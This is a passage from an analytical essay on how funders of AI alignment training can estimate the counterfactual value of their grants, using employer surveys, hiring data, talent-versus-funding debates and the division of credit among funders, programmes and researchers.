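80,000 Hours' *Recap* (2019) defended the figures as possible after many readers found it hard to believe that a research assistant could be worth a million dollars. Its example was GiveWell, which had about 25 employees and directed around $100 million a year to charities, so someone who improved its recommendations by 2% would add $2 million a year. That reasoning applies to an organisation that directs a great deal of other people's money, but it is much harder to apply to a small alignment team.

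80,000 Hours also thought the leaders had probably made mistakes. Most had spent only a couple of minutes on the question. A good colleague leaving is much easier to picture than how the team would adapt or what it could do with an extra half a million dollars. Leaders may also have wanted to make their staff look valuable. On the other hand, they could have undervalued a hire, for example by forgetting that a junior employee may later manage others or do good work elsewhere.

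Even an accurate answer can mislead, because it compares a person with money, and organisations differ in how much they need money. A charity that can already raise as much as it wants has little use for another million dollars, so it would ask for a huge sum to give up a member of staff, and that sum would reflect its finances more than the value of its staff. In principle the charity's leader could pass the money on to a poorer charity, but 80,000 Hours doubted that many leaders had considered this.

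The questions were also about people the organisation had already found and tested. If filling a job takes a month of senior staff time, which the organisation values at $100,000, then a current employee is worth $100,000 more to it than an equally good stranger.

Critics wondered why organisations that valued staff so highly were hiring slowly and rejecting people who seemed qualified. 80,000 Hours replied, in part, that new employees need training and supervision, that a small team can absorb only a few at a time, and that a bad hire can undo the work of several good ones. An organisation could therefore value its last hire highly without being in a hurry to make another.

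One critic with experience of recruitment thought this reply made the figures even less useful. If hiring takes so much senior time, anyone comparing a job with a donation has to subtract the value of that time, because a donation doesn't take any. 80,000 Hours agreed about the time spent finding someone, which it estimated at one month of senior time. It valued that month at about five months of a junior employee's time, which would reduce a junior hire's value over three years by 14%. It thought most leaders had already allowed for the time spent supervising the new hire. The critic, who had heard several of them talk about it, doubted this.

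If one more hire was worth so much, organisations could have tried offering higher salaries. In comments 80,000 Hours collected in 2017, one leader guessed that paying 50% more would bring in about 10% more hires. But it would be unfair to pay only the newcomers more, so total costs would rise by about 30%. For an organisation that spends $3 million a year and hires ten people, that is $900,000 a year for one additional hire. The leader also expected some benefit from happier and more productive staff, but on these numbers an organisation could pay ordinary salaries and still sensibly value one more good applicant at several hundred thousand dollars. Other leaders said that the people they needed hardly existed at any salary.

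### First choice, second choice or nobody

Only the newest survey, Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey*, asked about the runner-up. It questioned 25 people at a meeting for leaders of organisations that support the effective altruism movement. The organisers had invited them mainly for their knowledge of funding and of the movement's public image, so they may not be typical even of people in effective altruism.

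Respondents imagined a normal hiring round at their organisation and said how much money would make up for each of three disappointments. The amounts below are means.

| Disappointment | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| hiring their second choice instead of their first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| leaving the job unfilled | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| the movement not gaining a person with the same potential lifetime impact | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

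In the last row, the money would go to the movement as a whole, for example to one of its large funders. The medians for the first row were $50,000 and $225,000, about half the means. The highest answer to each question was typically 100 to 1,000 times the lowest. Rethink Priorities points out that this needn't mean the leaders disagreed, since a hire may be worth far more to one organisation than to another.

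The 2024 amounts for a single job are much lower than the 2018 ones. Under the 2018 survey's question, nobody could employ the person for three years, and there was no allowance for a replacement. A leader in 2024 who loses their first choice can still hire their second, and the first choice can work elsewhere.

Attendees had 30 minutes to complete the survey, which also covered topics such as how many people should visit the movement's websites. Two said afterwards that they had felt rushed, and one would have preferred to discuss the value of staff properly in small groups. David Moss, who wrote the report with Willem Sleegers, replied that people had now given very high answers to several differently worded questions. He suspected that if the answers were misleading, it was more because respondents wanted to give a socially acceptable answer than because they were confused.

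Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism emailed about 200 other organisations. Only seven replied, and five of them answered the questions about hires. Their valuations were no lower, but we can't conclude much from five answers.

### How much of the work a second choice would do

Going by the means, hiring the first choice instead of the second is worth about a third as much as hiring the first choice instead of nobody (33% for junior jobs and 31% for senior ones). The second choice would therefore provide about two thirds of the first choice's value.

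This makes *r* about 0.67 in the displacement formula. If the number of posts is fixed and the runner-up leaves the field, *K* is 0.33, so a funder could claim a third of its trainee's work. If one more candidate adds half a job on average, *K* is 0.67.

The ratio is more trustworthy than the dollar amounts in one respect. A leader whose organisation has more money than it can use will ask for a large sum in answer to both questions, and dividing one answer by the other cancels most of that exaggeration.

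Still, a ratio of means can be far from the ratio most people's answers give. Suppose nine leaders each value their first choice at $20,000 more than their second and $200,000 more than an empty post. A tenth, from a much richer organisation, gives figures of $1 million and $2 million. The ratio of the means is 31%, very close to the real result, although the ratio for nine of the ten leaders is 10%.

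Rethink Priorities also calculated ratios for individual respondents. The median respondent valued filling a junior job about five times as highly as getting their first choice instead of their second, and a senior job about four times as highly. A second choice would therefore provide about 80% of the first choice's value in a junior job and 75% in a senior one. With a fixed number of posts, *K* would be about 0.2 for junior jobs and 0.25 for senior ones. These figures are a better guide to a typical job than the one-third ratio.

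Either way, the sample is tiny. Judging by the published averages, 19 people answered the junior question about their second choice and 18 answered the one about an unfilled job. The person who answered only the first question seems to have said $200,000. Without that answer, the junior ratio falls from 33% to 30%.

Luck in a hiring round can exaggerate the gap between two candidates, but there are good reasons to expect a real gap at the top. The *Recap* notes that if ability varies among a hundred people the way height does, the best is as far ahead of the second best as the 36th is ahead of the 50th.

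How leaders accounted for costs could matter more than any of this. 80,000 Hours gives an example in which each employee takes up $100,000 of a manager's time a year. Candidate A would produce work worth $150,000 and candidate B work worth $110,000. After subtracting the manager's time, A is worth $50,000 and B $10,000.

So B would do 73% of A's work but provide only 20% of A's net value. If B is the runner-up and would otherwise leave the field, *K* is 0.27 when measured by work and 0.8 when measured by net value. By either measure, the employer gains $40,000 a year from having A rather than B. A funder would go wrong only by mixing the two measures, for example by multiplying 0.8 by A's years of research.

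The figures in the 2024 survey are easy to misread as the full value of a hire's work. An organisation that leaves a job unfilled keeps the salary, so a careful leader would have subtracted it, and the published figures would be net values. Suppose a junior hire costs $300,000 in salary and supervision over a few years. Adding that back makes the first choice's work worth about $572,000 and the second choice's about $483,000. The second choice then does 84% as much work as the first, and *K* for a fixed post falls from 0.33 to 0.16. The lower figure would be the right one, because the formula counts years of research.

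Rethink Priorities seems to have assumed the opposite, that leaders had not subtracted the costs of hiring. The median value they gave a second-choice junior candidate was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might be no more than an organisation spends on making a hire. In that case, many employers would do better to leave the job empty, and a trainee who took it would displace nobody. But if leaders had already subtracted the costs, the $95,000 is net gain, and the runner-up was well worth hiring. The survey included no question about whether they had.

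The employers' answers don't narrow *K* much. Raising *r* from 0.67 to 0.8 lowers *K* from 0.33 to 0.2 when posts are fixed, and only from 0.67 to 0.6 when each candidate adds half a job. *K* depends more on whether the employer had a fixed number of posts.

### Whether a recruit justifies a $2 million budget

The largest amounts in the 2024 survey are for a new person joining the movement. Rethink Priorities concluded from them that a project would seem to warrant a budget of $2 million a year if it recruits one person a year who is as good as a typical junior hire and would not have joined otherwise. Even a 10% chance of one such recruit might justify $200,000.

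A funder can't claim the headline figure for everyone it trains who later finds a job. Given the earlier probabilities for Ines, the funder could expect to claim about two of her six years in the field. If the value of her career is spread evenly over those years, her training is worth roughly $700,000 on this scale, a third of the headline figure.

The valuation also assumes that the recruit is as good as the people these organisations actually hire, and many trainees never get an offer.

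We don't know whether the respondents allowed for displacement. If they imagined the recruit adding a lifetime of work to the movement without displacing anyone, the funder should also multiply by *K*. With a *K* of 0.6, Ines's $700,000 becomes $420,000. If they had already allowed for the people a recruit would displace, multiplying by *K* would count that loss twice.

Even for a recruit who passes all these tests, $2 million is the most anyone should pay, because at that price the movement is no better off than if it had kept the money. A project that gets the same result for $500,000 is clearly a better use of the money. In a footnote, Rethink Priorities concedes that this value doesn't necessarily determine the budget, because one might also adjust for risk and for what the project's resources could achieve elsewhere.

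A commenter, Vasco Grilo, pointed out that the answers are hard to reconcile. If a senior person adds $455,278 to an organisation by taking a job that the runner-up would otherwise get, they would need to take 16 such jobs to add the $7.3 million they are supposedly worth to the movement. At ten years a job, that would take 160 years. For a junior hire, the published means imply 23 jobs. Grilo concluded that leaders were overestimating the value of new people relative to money.

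Moss preferred to divide the lifetime value by the value of filling a job rather than leaving it empty, which gives about five. He thought five was a plausible number of jobs for one career, and added that people may become more valuable with experience or do good outside their jobs. His comparison works if the person's jobs would otherwise have stayed empty. If employers would usually have hired someone else, as Grilo believed, Grilo's comparison is the right one and the $2 million is much too high.

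The question in the 2018 survey was closer to a training funder's own decision. 80,000 Hours asked how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add to the community one person who could get a job in technical AI safety research at OpenAI, DeepMind or the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million and the mean was $3.3 million. The 10th percentile was $350,000 and the 90th was $8.2 million.

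Here too, the question assumed that the new person would come from nowhere, and respondents had to guess what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money. Some may have assumed that it would cut other AI safety grants that year, and others that it would give slightly less to global health in thirty years' time. Their answers are hard to average meaningfully because the same sum is worth a different amount under each assumption.

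In the *Recap*, 80,000 Hours drafted a better question, in which a genie offers an employer a choice. The genie can either create an applicant who is as far ahead of the next best as the employer's last hire appeared to be before starting work, or give a sum of money to any organisations the employer names. This would deal with the runner-up, the cost of testing people and the charity that already has enough money. But 80,000 Hours worried that such a complicated question would produce less reliable answers, and it hadn't yet tried the question on anyone.

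### What AI safety employers say

Employers in AI safety have described the people they want but haven't said how much a new hire is worth to them. Their descriptions still give some idea of which trainees would be hard to replace.

In early 2024, yams, Jones and colleagues held 31 interviews for MATS with researchers, funders and leaders of organisations. They sorted researchers into three types. "Iterators" run experiments quickly and learn from the results, "connectors" come up with new research agendas, and "amplifiers" manage people and projects. Small nonprofits and the safety teams at the largest AI companies most wanted iterators, while organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers.

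Few employers wanted connectors, although many people applying to training programmes hoped to become connectors. One interviewee said there were already plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. An inexperienced connector who found a job in 2024 had therefore probably beaten several similar candidates. An experienced iterator was more likely to be doing work that would otherwise have waited, because the AI companies' safety teams had long lists of experiments that nobody had time to run.

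More recent surveys suggest that newly trained researchers are not the hardest people to find. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) summarises 80,000 Hours' survey of AI safety leaders and lists the scarce candidates as chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that employers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about the risks of AI.

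For a junior research job, the second-choice candidate may well be almost as good as the first. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. Many of the runners-up for junior jobs must now be fellows themselves, and sometimes the same funder will have paid to train both finalists.

A senior trainee is probably worth more to a funder. In the 2024 survey, the median respondent valued a senior hire four to five times as highly as a junior one. The interviews MATS held in late 2025 also suggest this, since the employers interviewed were short of people who could supervise others.

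Those employers also said that when they judge a candidate from a fellowship, they trust the word of a colleague who has worked with that person far more than a degree, an interview or even a publication. Some wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship does, though the fellows would do less research. In 2024, yams and colleagues had already written that MATS found it more reliable to pick people who were "90 percent of the way there" than to train even a fast learner from scratch.

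Part of what an employer gains from a fellowship is knowledge of whom to hire. If that saves a month of a senior researcher's time, the funder can claim that month, even if the fellow would have entered the field anyway. The funder can claim more if the employer would otherwise have chosen a weaker candidate. But it should not claim the fellow's whole career, because the fellow already had most of the ability the employer is paying for.

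These preferences may not last. By late 2025, employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer junior people to carry out technical work, because AI would do more of it. Most technical organisations in the MATS interviews thought that connectors would become more valuable within two years. If they are right, a fellow whom a programme chose in 2024 for running experiments quickly may soon be easy to replace, and a fellow with good ideas of their own may become hard to replace.

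## Whether people or money were in short supply

An employer with many other good candidates could easily have replaced Ines, so the supply of people largely determines *K*, the share of her work that nobody else would have done. The supply of money largely determines *P*, the probability that no other funder would have paid to train her, because her fellowship could have replaced its funder more easily if more funders had money to spare.

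People describe a field as talent-constrained if they think it mainly lacks suitable people, and as funding-constrained if they think it mainly lacks money. Neither is simply good news for a training funder. If suitable people are scarce, a new researcher probably takes a job that would otherwise have stayed empty, which makes *K* high. But funders in such a field often have more money than they can spend well, so one of them would probably have paid for the training anyway, which makes *P* low. Some invented values show how this works out:

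| Candidates for each job | Funders willing to pay for training | *K* | *P* | *K* × *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| few | many | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| many | few | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 |
| few | few | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| many | many | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

A funder who describes alignment as desperately short of people, and assumes that nobody else would have paid, is claiming the 0.64 figure. That figure may well have been right for some early grants, made when the field had few researchers and few funders. The 0.09 figure is also possible, since funders can have plenty of money while employers turn good candidates away, for example because they have too few senior staff to supervise them.

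### Two funders and one grant

Suppose two foundations, Alder and Birch, both like a training programme that needs $300,000. After allowing for displacement and what the trainees would have done anyway, the programme adds 12 years of alignment research. Alder pays, but there is a 70% chance Birch would have paid if Alder hadn't, so *P* is 0.3 and Alder can claim 3.6 years directly.

There is also a 70% chance that Alder's grant has left Birch with $300,000 that it would otherwise have spent. *F*, the last term in the formula, depends on what Birch does with that money.

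| Birch spends the money on | Research this buys | *F* | Alder's total credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| another training programme, almost as good | 10 years | 7 years | 10.6 years |
| an alignment project it had thought barely worth funding | 3 years | 2.1 years | 5.7 years |
| malaria nets, or nothing for now | none | 0 | 3.6 years |

If Birch is short of money, it has probably been turning down good programmes, and the $300,000 will go to the best of them. Alder then gets credit for most of the 12 years whether or not Birch would have stepped in. If Birch has plenty of money, it has already funded every programme it thinks is good, so the extra $300,000 goes to something much weaker or stays in the bank. So when money is plentiful, *P* and *F* are both low, and a funder can't defend its claim by saying that it freed another funder's money.

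To estimate *F*, Alder needs to know how good the next grant on Birch's list is. The average quality of Birch's grants will usually be higher, so using it would give Alder too much credit.

Something similar happened in 2015. Elon Musk had given $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) reports that Open Philanthropy then gave another $1 million, its estimate of what the remaining high-quality proposals needed. If another donor had paid that million first, Open Philanthropy would have kept its money and, by its own judgement, had no high-quality proposals left to spend it on.

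### The 2015 case for talent gaps

Benjamin Todd, who wrote that article, thought the effective altruism movement worried far too much about money. By his definition, a cause has a gap for some type of talent if one more paid worker of that type would achieve much more than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. He accepted that money can always buy talent at some rate, but said that where there is a gap, it does so slowly or at an unusually high price.

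AI safety was one of Todd's main examples. Two research centres, at Oxford and Cambridge, had raised large grants and might not find enough good researchers to spend them on. Other funders, some of them billionaires, wanted to pay for safety research but didn't think there were enough people able to do it. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the skills took many years to acquire and few people were interested in the subject.

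Todd argued more generally that a shortage of money is easier to fix than a shortage of people. Any donor's money will do, but finding the right people and building a team whose members trust one another takes years. Large funders can also take the best opportunities, which leaves less for other donors to achieve. Todd expected Open Philanthropy's grants to grow from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions, and he knew of nothing that would increase the number of suitable people as quickly.

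Pay scales provide another argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Todd recalls biomedical researchers saying that the best people in a laboratory often produce far more than their colleagues. Because the laboratory effectively has to pay them all much the same, an additional outstanding researcher is worth much more than the salary, however much money the laboratory has. Effective altruism organisations seemed to agree with Todd. When 80,000 Hours surveyed them in 2017, they thought that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more good, and doubling their funding 28% more.

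Todd's definition compares a researcher with a salary, not with the cost of training one. A field can therefore have a serious talent gap and still badly need money for training. A talent gap is one of the best reasons to pay for training, but it doesn't show that the money had to come from a particular funder.

Todd also mentioned funders who held back because they doubted that anyone could make progress on AI safety. Earlier demonstrations of progress had brought in a lot more money. A trainee who did convincing work in those years may therefore have attracted funding for other researchers too. The formula leaves out this effect, so it probably undervalues some of the earliest training grants.

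### Strong applicants who couldn't get jobs

Organisations rejected many applicants, which was hard to explain if they badly needed people. *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, a pseudonymous post from 2019, describes 20 applications to organisations in or near the effective altruism movement, none of which led to an offer. The applicant had ranked 16th among about 6,000 medical students in Germany and had published eight peer-reviewed papers. The applications took seven or eight weeks of full-time work. The applicant withdrew from three of the 20, and few of the jobs involved technical research on AI. But the applicant also knew several people with similar records who had been rejected everywhere they applied.

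One person's bad year could be bad luck, so figures from whole hiring rounds are more useful. *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, by the blogger agent18, collects several. In 2018 Open Philanthropy wanted to hire five general researchers. It received more than 100 strong applications, interviewed 59 people, offered 17 of them a three-month trial and hired five. It thought several of the people it met could excel there in future, but it couldn't absorb more at the time. A smaller organisation outside the movement's main cities received 66 applications in two weeks for two jobs.

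These numbers fit poorly with the idea of a talent gap. A funder that had trained one of Open Philanthropy's five hires could hardly claim that the job would otherwise have stayed empty.

80,000 Hours had changed its language by November 2018, when its article *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* conceded that fields usually lack people with particular skills rather than talent in general. In AI, the missing people included machine learning researchers who understood the alignment problem and could open up new lines of work, and people who could run a nonprofit with fewer than 50 staff.

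An organisation can reject hundreds of applicants and still be short of staff, because the more unusual the person it needs, the more applicants it will reject and the longer the job will stay open. 80,000 Hours says that employers typically accept 1–10% of applicants. Even an employer three times as keen to hire as usual would accept only 3–30%.

That explains most rejections well, but it doesn't fit Open Philanthropy's hiring round very well. Open Philanthropy thought it had rejected people who could do the job, but it lacked the capacity to manage them. 80,000 Hours also allows for such cases. Several organisations in its 2018 survey said that neither money nor hiring was their main problem. It had also seen jobs that were hard to fill a couple of years earlier attract so many good applicants that employers couldn't tell the best ones apart.

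agent18 later wrote that the essay had used "talent-constrained" in too many senses. So did almost everyone else in this debate. A training funder can avoid the problem by leaving the field's overall condition aside and asking about the job its trainee actually took. A shortage of people who can run nonprofits does nothing to raise the *K* of somebody who joins an interpretability team.

### Before and after FTX

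By 2021 the movement seemed to have more money than ever. In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Todd estimated the wealth of the movement's donors at about $46 billion. About $22.5 billion of this was the money behind Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, and $16.5 billion belonged to the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The total had grown by about 37% a year since 2015, while the number of people active in the movement had grown more slowly, to about 7,400.

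Todd illustrated the imbalance with numbers he described as partly made up. In his example, donors have $50 billion and the movement has 7,500 people. Employing 30% of them at $100,000 each costs $225 million a year. At 2% a year, the $50 billion provides $1 billion annually, indefinitely, which leaves $775 million a year after paying those employees.

Todd warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and its charitable arm, the Future Fund, collapsed with it, leaving some people without grants they had been promised.

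If we take FTX's $16.5 billion out of Todd's illustration, the remaining $33.5 billion still provides $670 million a year, $445 million more than the cost of employing the same 30%. By this reasoning, people were still much scarcer than money in 2023, though that seems to conflict with the experience of trainees who had just lost their grants.

The illustration is misleading because trainees depend on what billionaires give away, not on their total wealth. 80,000 Hours put the movement's giving at about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of that wealth. Giving can also change quickly. Even excluding FTX, funding for recruiting people to the movement, raising money and researching priorities rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023.

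*P* must have changed just as fast. In the summer of 2022, a promising person whom one funder rejected could apply to the Future Fund. By December they couldn't, and everyone else who had relied on the Future Fund was applying to the remaining funders. A funder might reasonably have used a *P* of 0.2 for a grant in August and 0.7 for the same grant in December.

Suppose a funder paid for Ines's training in September 2022, when the Future Fund would have promised her the same amount, payable in December. The grant looked unnecessary at the time, but the Future Fund would never have paid, so her training depended on the grant. The funder should judge its staff's choices using the *P* they could have estimated in September, but it can use what happened later when reporting what the grant achieved.

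### When more money mostly raises pay

When a field has money but lacks researchers, higher pay adds to their number only slowly, because they take years to train. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), the economist Austan Goolsbee found that increases in US government research spending had raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in subjects close to defence, such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Most research spending goes on salaries, so part of the extra money had bought the same research at a higher price. He estimated that studies which ignored this could overstate the effect of government research spending by 30–50%. Private companies also had to pay their scientists more, so they probably did less research.

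Suppose funders give safety organisations 10% more to spend on salaries. If the number of researchers can't change that year, pay rises by 10% and no more research gets done. If the number of researchers and their pay rise by the same percentage, each rises by about 5%, and funders get about half the extra research they hoped for.

Paul Romer, another economist, concluded that governments should pay to train more scientists. In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2000), he argued that the United States had spent heavily on increasing demand for scientists, through research grants and tax credits, while neglecting supply. He proposed, among other things, a fellowship that graduate students could take to the university of their choice. A career grant that an alignment trainee can use for any course or placement works similarly.

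How far this applies to alignment depends on how long it takes to produce a researcher. Kairos used to think its most promising participants needed one to three years to start having an impact. It now thinks they need five to nine months, mainly because they feel more urgency and are more willing to leave a degree or a well-paid job. Alignment organisations also recruit from the much larger technology industry, so a modest increase in their budgets should have little effect on what a junior engineer earns. But no programme can quickly produce someone with eight years' experience of supervising alignment research, so two funders who both want to expand their favourite organisations may end up bidding for the same person.

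Some critics thought that talent gaps were a matter of low pay. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Talent constraints vs funding constraints* attributes a version of this view to Vipul Naik, who suggested that some organisations might not be offering enough. A friend who commented on agent18's essay compared researchers to onions. When nobody will sell onions at ten rupees a kilo, people don't conclude that there are no onions. The friend suggested that an organisation is short of money if it can't find a researcher at its current salary and can't afford a higher one.

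In a sense it is, but the higher salary may cost more than it seems, because the organisation may feel obliged to give its existing staff the same rise.

A $30,000 fellowship doesn't always add a researcher to the field. If it raises the chance that someone enters by 12 percentage points, each additional researcher costs $250,000, before the programme's running costs. Training may well still be the cheaper way to get one more researcher, but at that price a funder ought to check whether a better salary would have persuaded an experienced person to move.

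### Trainees, mentors and posts in 2026

In 2026 the field seems to have plenty of beginners. Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found that many technical research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants and still expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows this year.

There are far fewer jobs for them. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 620 people working full-time on technical AI safety. If that number grew by a quarter in a year, there would be 155 new jobs. The count may well be too low, since others in the field speak of a few thousand researchers, and Żurek lists a reliable total among the figures she would most like someone to publish. But even if there were 3,000, the same growth would add only 750 jobs.

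This doesn't mean that most fellows will be unemployed. Many are students who aren't looking for a job yet, and some do two or three fellowships in a row, so the total includes them more than once. Posts also open up when people leave. Still, double counting would have to be very common for a few hundred posts to be enough for 2,000 fellows.

The 25% annual growth rate comes from Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders*. Applications for MATS fellowships were growing by a factor of 1.8 a year and applications from would-be mentors by a factor of 2.2, while the number of working researchers was growing by a factor of only 1.25. If fellowship applications and the number of working researchers kept growing at these rates for three years, the number of applications per researcher would triple.

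Kidd warned that the post had less evidence behind it than he would like, and an earlier version gave 1.5 instead of 2.2 for mentors. Counts of full-time staff suggest that technical safety work has grown by about 21% a year, which is close to his 1.25. Applications are a poorer measure, because one person can send several. Kairos received 6,000 applications for a recent round of SPAR, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and reports that many of the additional ones were weak. The number of good applications also rose, but more slowly.

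Kidd concluded that the field needs more people to start organisations and training programmes. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one critic replied that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and FAR.AI could already take on a great many people, so anyone who merely wanted a larger field could send them there. If the critic is right, a trainee who joins one of these organisations displaces hardly anyone, and *K* is high. But the critic also thought much of the work would be useless or harmful, in which case a high *K* would not be to the funder's credit. The claim that these organisations could take on so many people is also hard to reconcile with the headcount limits that some large organisations described to MATS Research.

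The same critic believed that the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse. Kidd answered that MATS had accepted 33% of applicants in the summer of 2022 and 4.3% in the summer of 2025, and that fellows' technical scores and mentors' ratings had risen. This did not persuade the critic, because more applicants attracted by well-paid jobs would also lower the acceptance rate. Kidd's figures are good evidence that fellows have become better engineers, but much weaker evidence about whether they understand why AI might be dangerous, which was the critic's concern.

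The evidence on mentors is mixed. Employers say they lack people who can supervise others, and Kidd considers strong mentors much rarer than strong fellows. Yet more and more people offer to mentor at MATS, which accepted all of them in 2022 and 27% for the winter of 2026. Perhaps many of those it rejects aren't experienced enough. Or MATS may have more good mentors than it has staff and desks for, in which case money could buy more training.

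If good mentors are scarce, an extra training place uses up mentoring time as well as grant money. Suppose a senior researcher spends half a day a week for ten weeks supervising Ines. That takes a week from the researcher's own work, which may be worth a month or two of Ines's. The funder should subtract that lost work from the total it claims or, if the mentor would otherwise have taken another fellow, subtract the value of that fellow's training.

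The clearest shortage is of people who don't do research. In April Kairos argued that the field's biggest shortage was now of generalists, who run programmes, manage projects and start organisations. Research vacancies often attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies often drew hundreds of applications but no more than five qualified applicants. Kairos had an interest in saying this because it was launching a programme for generalists, but Żurek reached a similar conclusion. Experienced heads of operations were particularly hard to find, and hiring one might allow an organisation to take on several more researchers.

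*K* is therefore probably low for a typical new researcher in 2026 and high for somebody who can manage an organisation. Funders have begun to respond. MATS has added a track for founders and field-builders, and Kairos is recruiting for ten jobs of its own, which could draw on the same small group that other organisations are trying to hire from. Bergal would welcome that, because she thinks many of the people now joining large safety organisations could start a training programme or join one early, and would achieve more that way. A funder who agrees with her can count their move as a gain, while one who disagrees has to deduct the work they would have done elsewhere.

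### Whether another funder would have paid in 2026

Żurek thinks Coefficient Giving probably provides well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. This makes *P* differ greatly between funders.

Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Few other funders of AI safety could replace a grant of that size, and the Transformative AI Fund, which started with about $1 million, certainly couldn't. Without Coefficient Giving, Kairos might have raised enough to keep its most successful programmes going, but it would surely have had to give up most of its expansion. *P* is therefore close to 1 for most of the $50 million and lower for the first few million.

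A small funder that supports the kind of project Coefficient Giving likes is in the opposite position. If it hadn't paid, Coefficient Giving might have, and would hardly have noticed the cost. The small funder will usually make more difference by looking for projects that Coefficient Giving won't support. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, there are whole groups of such projects, because Coefficient Giving has to be careful about its public position.

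Some programmes have several backers. FAR.AI, which does safety research and runs events for people in the field, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the main supporters. If one of them had dropped out, the others could have covered at least part of its share. But they might not have covered all of it, since each may already have given as much as it wanted to.

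Other backers look independent but rely on the same funder. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) used to fund AI safety groups at universities directly, then closed that programme and handed most of the funding over to Kairos. A student group rejected by Kairos could now apply to another programme that also runs on Coefficient Giving's money. The group would see two possible funders, but Coefficient Giving should count them as one. When it estimates *P* for all its training grants together, it should leave out every alternative that it pays for itself.

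Someone also has to award the money before it reaches a trainee. Żurek cites an estimate that 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and that they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Bergal's team had 11 staff when she described its work, and gave away over $150 million in 2025, or roughly $14 million per staff member. Grantmakers described promising opportunities they had to pass up because nobody had time to look into them.

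So *P* can be high even in a well-funded field. Birch may have $300,000 to spare and like the idea of the programme, but it won't pay if the application is still unread when the course begins. For the same reason, staff time may be the most valuable thing Alder frees. If Alder's staff spend two weeks investigating a programme that Birch's staff would otherwise have investigated, Birch can use those two weeks to find another good grant. Small grants to individuals need the most attention per dollar, so a busy funder is probably most likely to miss them.

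Żurek expected that a stock market flotation of Anthropic would bring the field far more money than it was ready to manage. She cited a prediction market that put the chance of this happening by the end of March 2027 at 84%, and Anthropic went public in November 2026. Some of its shareholders care about AI safety and may become major donors, but it is too early to tell how much they will give or whether they will fund training.

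If the new donors do pay for training, *P* will fall for everyone else, but *K* could rise, because they may also pay for new jobs. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued in the spring that once money is plentiful, the field will run short of good people to spend it on, and that funders should start training people before the money arrives because training takes time. A funder who followed that advice could do well on both *P* and *K*, having paid when few others would and produced researchers just as employers could afford them. That depends on new donors finding enough grantmakers and employers finding enough supervisors, and a flotation doesn't provide either.

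### What vacancy data would settle

Much of this argument has gone on for a decade because nobody has kept good records of vacancies. For each job, an employer could record:

- the salary, and whether it had to raise it
- how long the search took
- how many applicants were good enough to hire
- how many people turned the job down
- whether it hired anyone in the end

If searches for a kind of job usually take six months and produce one acceptable candidate, people are scarce and *K* is high. If they take six weeks and produce eight, the field has too few of those jobs, and training another person for one will mostly displace someone else. The records might well show both, with eight good candidates for each junior research job and none for a head of operations.

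Counting vacancies would still make money look more plentiful than it is, because organisations don't advertise posts they can't afford. Employers would also have to say how many more people they would hire with 20% more money, with another senior supervisor, or with five more applicants as good as their last recruit. If most would hire more people with the supervisor than with the money or the applicants, a training funder would do better to help experienced researchers become managers than to pay for more beginners.

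Funders could estimate *P* from their own files, whereas even perfect vacancy data wouldn't reveal it. Suppose a funder looks up 40 career grant applicants it wanted to support but couldn't afford to. If 24 of them found the money elsewhere within six months, *P* for similar applicants is about 0.4. To estimate *F*, the funder could then ask those who funded the 24 what they would have funded instead.

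## Dividing credit among the funder, the programme and the researcher

A funder that has estimated *K* and *P* knows roughly what its own grant changed. The programme that trained Ines can make the same calculation, and so can her mentor. Even if they all calculate correctly, their answers will usually add up to more research than Ines did.

### Why the claims don't add up

Suppose Ines does six years of research that would not have happened if the funder who paid for her place, the mentor who taught her, or Ines herself had dropped out. Each therefore has counterfactual credit for all six years, so together they can claim eighteen.

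The same thing happens outside philanthropy. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, a blog post that defends such claims, gives the example of a debater who wins with two of three judges' votes. If either of those two judges had voted the other way, the debater would have lost, so the debater and both judges are each responsible for the whole victory.

None of these claims is false, but adding them makes no sense because they count the same six years of research. Without the funder, none of that research would have happened, so taking away the mentor as well would remove nothing more.

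The total can also come out too low. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, points out that neither Newton nor Leibniz gets any counterfactual credit for calculus, since each would have invented it without the other. Similarly, if two funders were both ready to pay for Ines's training, neither gets any counterfactual credit for it, although one of them did pay. Dividing every claim by the number of claimants doesn't correct this, because each claim is already zero.

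### The Shapley value

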